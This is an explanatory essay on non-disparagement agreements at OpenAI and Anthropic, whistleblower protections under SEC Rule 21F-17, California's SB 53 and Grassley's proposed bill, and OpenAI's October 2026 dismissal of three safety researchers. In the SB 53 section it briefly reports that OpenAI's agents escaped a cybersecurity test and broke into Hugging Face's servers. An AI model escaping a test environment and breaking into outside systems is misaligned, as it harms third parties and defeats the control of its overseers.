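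Hilton's critics replied that a test report especially unfavorable to OpenAI might count as disparagement. They also worried about secrecy. Readers can allow for a tester's OpenAI equity if she discloses it, but they can't allow for a promise not to criticize the company if she has also agreed to keep that promise secret. Even if the promise has never influenced her, readers have no way to check.

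Another commenter thought it unfair to accuse anyone of a breach of trust without evidence that the agreement had affected their work. Such evidence might be a bland statement about OpenAI from someone later found to have known of a serious problem that ordinary confidentiality did not cover. That standard is reasonable for blaming an individual but too demanding for deciding who should hold the job, because such evidence would rarely come to light. A person whose work includes public judgments of OpenAI should not have a promise in force to avoid unfavorable ones. For other oversight jobs, disclosure and the sale of any equity might be enough, but OpenAI's old terms required the company's permission even for disclosure.

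### Anthropic's agreements

Some of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over concerns about safety, and many in the field expected better of Anthropic. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he had private information about Anthropic's contracts. He was confident that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticize it or reveal the promise. He knew of no case where Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

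Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied a non-disparagement agreement to vested equity. It had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had since decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1. He wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on this point. The company, he said, would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

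Habryka objected to the word "unclear", because the agreements he had seen plainly prohibited any mention of the non-disparagement clause. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 agreed, saying that their own agreement had been very explicit. McCandlish then wrote that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, only saying that people could now discuss them, whatever the original terms. The former employee thought that McCandlish might not have known about their agreement. That is possible, but "unclear" was still the wrong word for at least one contract.

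The same former employee asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce the promise on subjects other than safety. Anthropic then released that person from the whole agreement. The former employee did not think Anthropic had acted very badly. Others asked why the company had said nothing in May, when the OpenAI story broke, and had explained its own practice only after Habryka wrote about it.

It is hard to tell how many people signed. One person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said the company had not offered them such an agreement. A current Anthropic employee found no such terms in their contract, but OpenAI's staff would not have found them in the papers they signed on joining either.

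A startup founder defended the terms as ordinary. The founder had received severance letter templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The founder also cited an estimate that 70% to 80% of startups use non-disparagement clauses, but it came from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and is weak evidence. The founder said companies want the clauses because they often cannot answer a dismissed employee's public complaints without risking a lawsuit or revealing private facts about other staff. Confidentiality also stops one departing employee from demanding the same payment as another. A lawyer who drafts such contracts had told Mowshowitz that they would be surprised if Anthropic did not use non-disparagement clauses, but thought OpenAI's seven-day deadline was unacceptable.

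This is a good defense of the payments, since people who refused Anthropic's terms lost only severance, but a weaker defense of keeping the agreements secret. A company can keep the size of a payment confidential and still let people say they have agreed not to criticize the company. Without that exception, Anthropic's terms could mislead outsiders just as OpenAI's had.

Outsiders still rely largely on what the two companies promised in 2024 to know what terms departing employees face in 2026. Both companies promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements. Neither ruled out a separate agreement with a particular person, and both said they would keep their existing mutual agreements.

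## Which warnings the law protects

In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement terms, which let them criticize the company, but ordinary confidentiality terms still barred them from revealing its secrets. A warning about an AI system is often of little use without some confidential detail, such as a test result. Whistleblower law determines whether an employee can safely pass that detail on, and in the United States it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Many of the risks that worry AI safety researchers break no law, so an employee can see a serious danger and have no violation to report.

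On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies described this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees signed by name, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic.

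The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. First, a company would not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit", a phrase broad enough to cover exclusion from a share sale. Second, it would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Third, it would let staff raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. If a company had no adequate anonymous process, employees would be free to go to the public first.

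The last request was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgment, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. That would be a real drawback, since safety researchers who are kept out of meetings learn of fewer problems to warn about. The signatories had limited the request to cases where other processes had failed, but employees would still have to judge for themselves whether they had.

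OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) reports that the company had also created an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline partly meets the second request. Platformer found that the accusations lacked detail, but accepted that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain this. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

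### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's critics could also use securities law. On July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote through a lawyer to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a formal complaint they had filed. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their law firm, lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's employment agreements: non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reports to the SEC, a requirement that employees get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, a requirement that they keep the agreements themselves confidential, and a waiver of the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers.

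Requiring consent can stop a report even if the company never refuses, because an employee who asks has told her employer that she plans to report. The rewards matter because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If a tip led the SEC to collect a $20 million penalty, the whistleblower would receive between $2 million and $6 million. An employee with $2 million of equity at stake might risk it for that reward, but not if she had signed away her right to the reward.

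The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone, including a private company, to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that an agreement can violate the rule even if it silences no one. The whistleblowers therefore did not need to find an employee who had kept quiet because of the contract. The paper also notes that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. But a researcher who thought a model was dangerous could use the rule only if the danger was connected to a securities violation, for example if OpenAI had misled its investors about it.

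The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This response did not clearly address the alleged waiver of rewards.

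Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, obtained a copy of the letter. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. An answer of zero to the last question could have meant that employees were afraid to ask. The SEC does not appear to have announced a penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint without saying so.

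### Laws written for AI

California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. Grassley introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the US Senate in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the office of cosponsor Chris Coons, argues that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government.

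| | SEC Rule 21F-17 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person may report | A possible violation of securities law | A danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger |
| To whom | The SEC | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company who can act on the report |
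| Who is covered | Anyone with information for the SEC | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Remedy | The SEC can fine the company | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Not known to have passed |

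SB 53 protects a report of danger only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the company's agents would escape from a cybersecurity test and break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as they did in July 2026. For SB 53 to protect her warning, she would have needed reason to believe that the same weakness could lead to a disaster on that scale. Grassley's bill would have required only a reasonable belief that OpenAI was failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security.

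Federal law has used that test for decades to protect government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But Grassley's bill treats the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger as the violation, not the danger itself. A company already working on the problem could argue that it had responded appropriately, and the employee would then have to show that it was reasonable for her to think otherwise.

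The clause on security lapses closely fits an older OpenAI case. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that he sent the board a memo about the company's weak defenses against espionage before OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says OpenAI told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. If that is right, he would have had a good claim under the bill, which protects reports within the company as well as to the government.

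He would still have had to deal with OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him, that he had leaked information. Grassley's bill borrows its burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would help in disputes like the one Sayidali and colleagues describe from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

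The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no later action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Grassley's original text already covered contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding them. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains a third version in a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 is the only one of the AI-specific measures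 that an employee can rely on.

### Exit agreements and equity

Under Grassley's bill, an employee could not sign away her rights or be forced to take her claim to private arbitration first. Even if she had promised never to criticize OpenAI, she could report a danger to Congress, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it. SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent the reports it protects. But neither measure bans non-disparagement agreements, so she could still break her promise by repeating the warning to a journalist.

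Grassley's bill might not have helped Kokotajlo, even though his case is often cited in its favor. The bill forbids companies from punishing people for making protected reports, but OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he would not sign a contract. The bill does cover some internal warnings, and according to the New York Times, Kokotajlo had told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". But OpenAI set the same condition for departing employees generally, so he would have struggled to show that it was punishing him for that warning.

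Sayidali and colleagues make the related criticism that the bills help only people who have already spoken. A person deciding whether to speak may not know that her agreement is unenforceable, and may fear a ruinous lawsuit even if she expects to win it. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage people from reporting for this reason. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and make it illegal to impose such an agreement at all. This seems the most useful change, because it would have let a regulator act on OpenAI's exit papers without waiting for an employee to refuse them.

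The bill does not mention equity. A court might decide that cancelling vested units is retaliation, because the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". But Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider the value of equity in a private company too speculative to award.

Whether the court counts the cancelled units could make a large difference. Suppose an engineer who earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in vested units reports a danger to Congress, and her employer dismisses her and cancels the units. By the time she wins her case a year later, she has lost $2.3 million, leaving aside interest, legal costs and reinstatement. Double back pay on her salary gives her $600,000, so she is $1.7 million worse off if the court does not count the units. If it also awards their full value, she receives $2.6 million and ends up $300,000 better off.

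Sayidali and colleagues propose one sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. It should also cover exclusion from tender offers, since an excluded critic who still held her units would have trouble proving what she had lost.

The bills also leave out people the company does not pay, such as academics who test its models for weaknesses. A company can close their accounts if they find something embarrassing. Koch, one of the three critics, runs an organization that supports AI whistleblowers and so might favor broad protection. But the SEC already pays rewards to outsiders, so there is a precedent for covering them.

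### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the testing organization METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, so that people could follow what the models were doing and why. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

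OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Early reports said they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) noted that OpenAI had not named the organization and that it was unclear how, if at all, the information related to the company's recent safety incidents.

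Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied that they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still developing them for an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to the letter, Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's model designs.

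The dismissed researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them are hard to reconcile with its public position. Korbak said the company told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) also reported the company's claim of a "pattern of misconduct", but OpenAI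 did not publish the specific violations.

OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same secrets. The researchers have given much more detail, but only about their own side. An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss the researchers.

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, a legal research organization, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, but not those who go to the press or to private third parties. He knew of no law that protected sharing information with an outside safety organization, as the researchers are accused of doing, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had treated the researchers fairly. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thought it looked as though OpenAI was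 firing whistleblowers.

Bullock's reading also holds for SB 53 and Grassley's bill, neither of which lists private safety groups among those an employee may report to. A claim based on what the three said inside OpenAI would have a better chance. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives. If he could show that he had warned them of a danger the law covers, and that the warning contributed to his dismissal, it would not matter that METR is a private body. But the researchers' main defense is that they were doing their jobs with the company's approval. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang's account of the email involves no report to anyone outside the company.

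Bullock is probably right that the law should not protect disclosure to any private group an employee trusts. Even the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted limits to protect trade secrets. The case for protecting disclosure to a few approved evaluators is stronger, because regulators may lack the expertise to judge a technical warning and METR has already examined OpenAI's internal records at the company's invitation. The House draft provides for independent organizations to audit AI developers, and Congress could also protect employees who report to those organizations.

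Little is publicly known about the three researchers' equity or exit terms, and they mention neither in their letter. OpenAI's older documents let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, but it promised in May 2024 not to cancel vested units, which should protect whatever the three had earned. They would ordinarily lose any unvested units, which may have cost Wang a good deal because she had returned to OpenAI only in 2025. All three publicly criticized the company about a week after it dismissed them, so either they had not promised to stay silent or they were willing to break that promise. If OpenAI excluded them from a share sale in response, they might not find out until the next sale.
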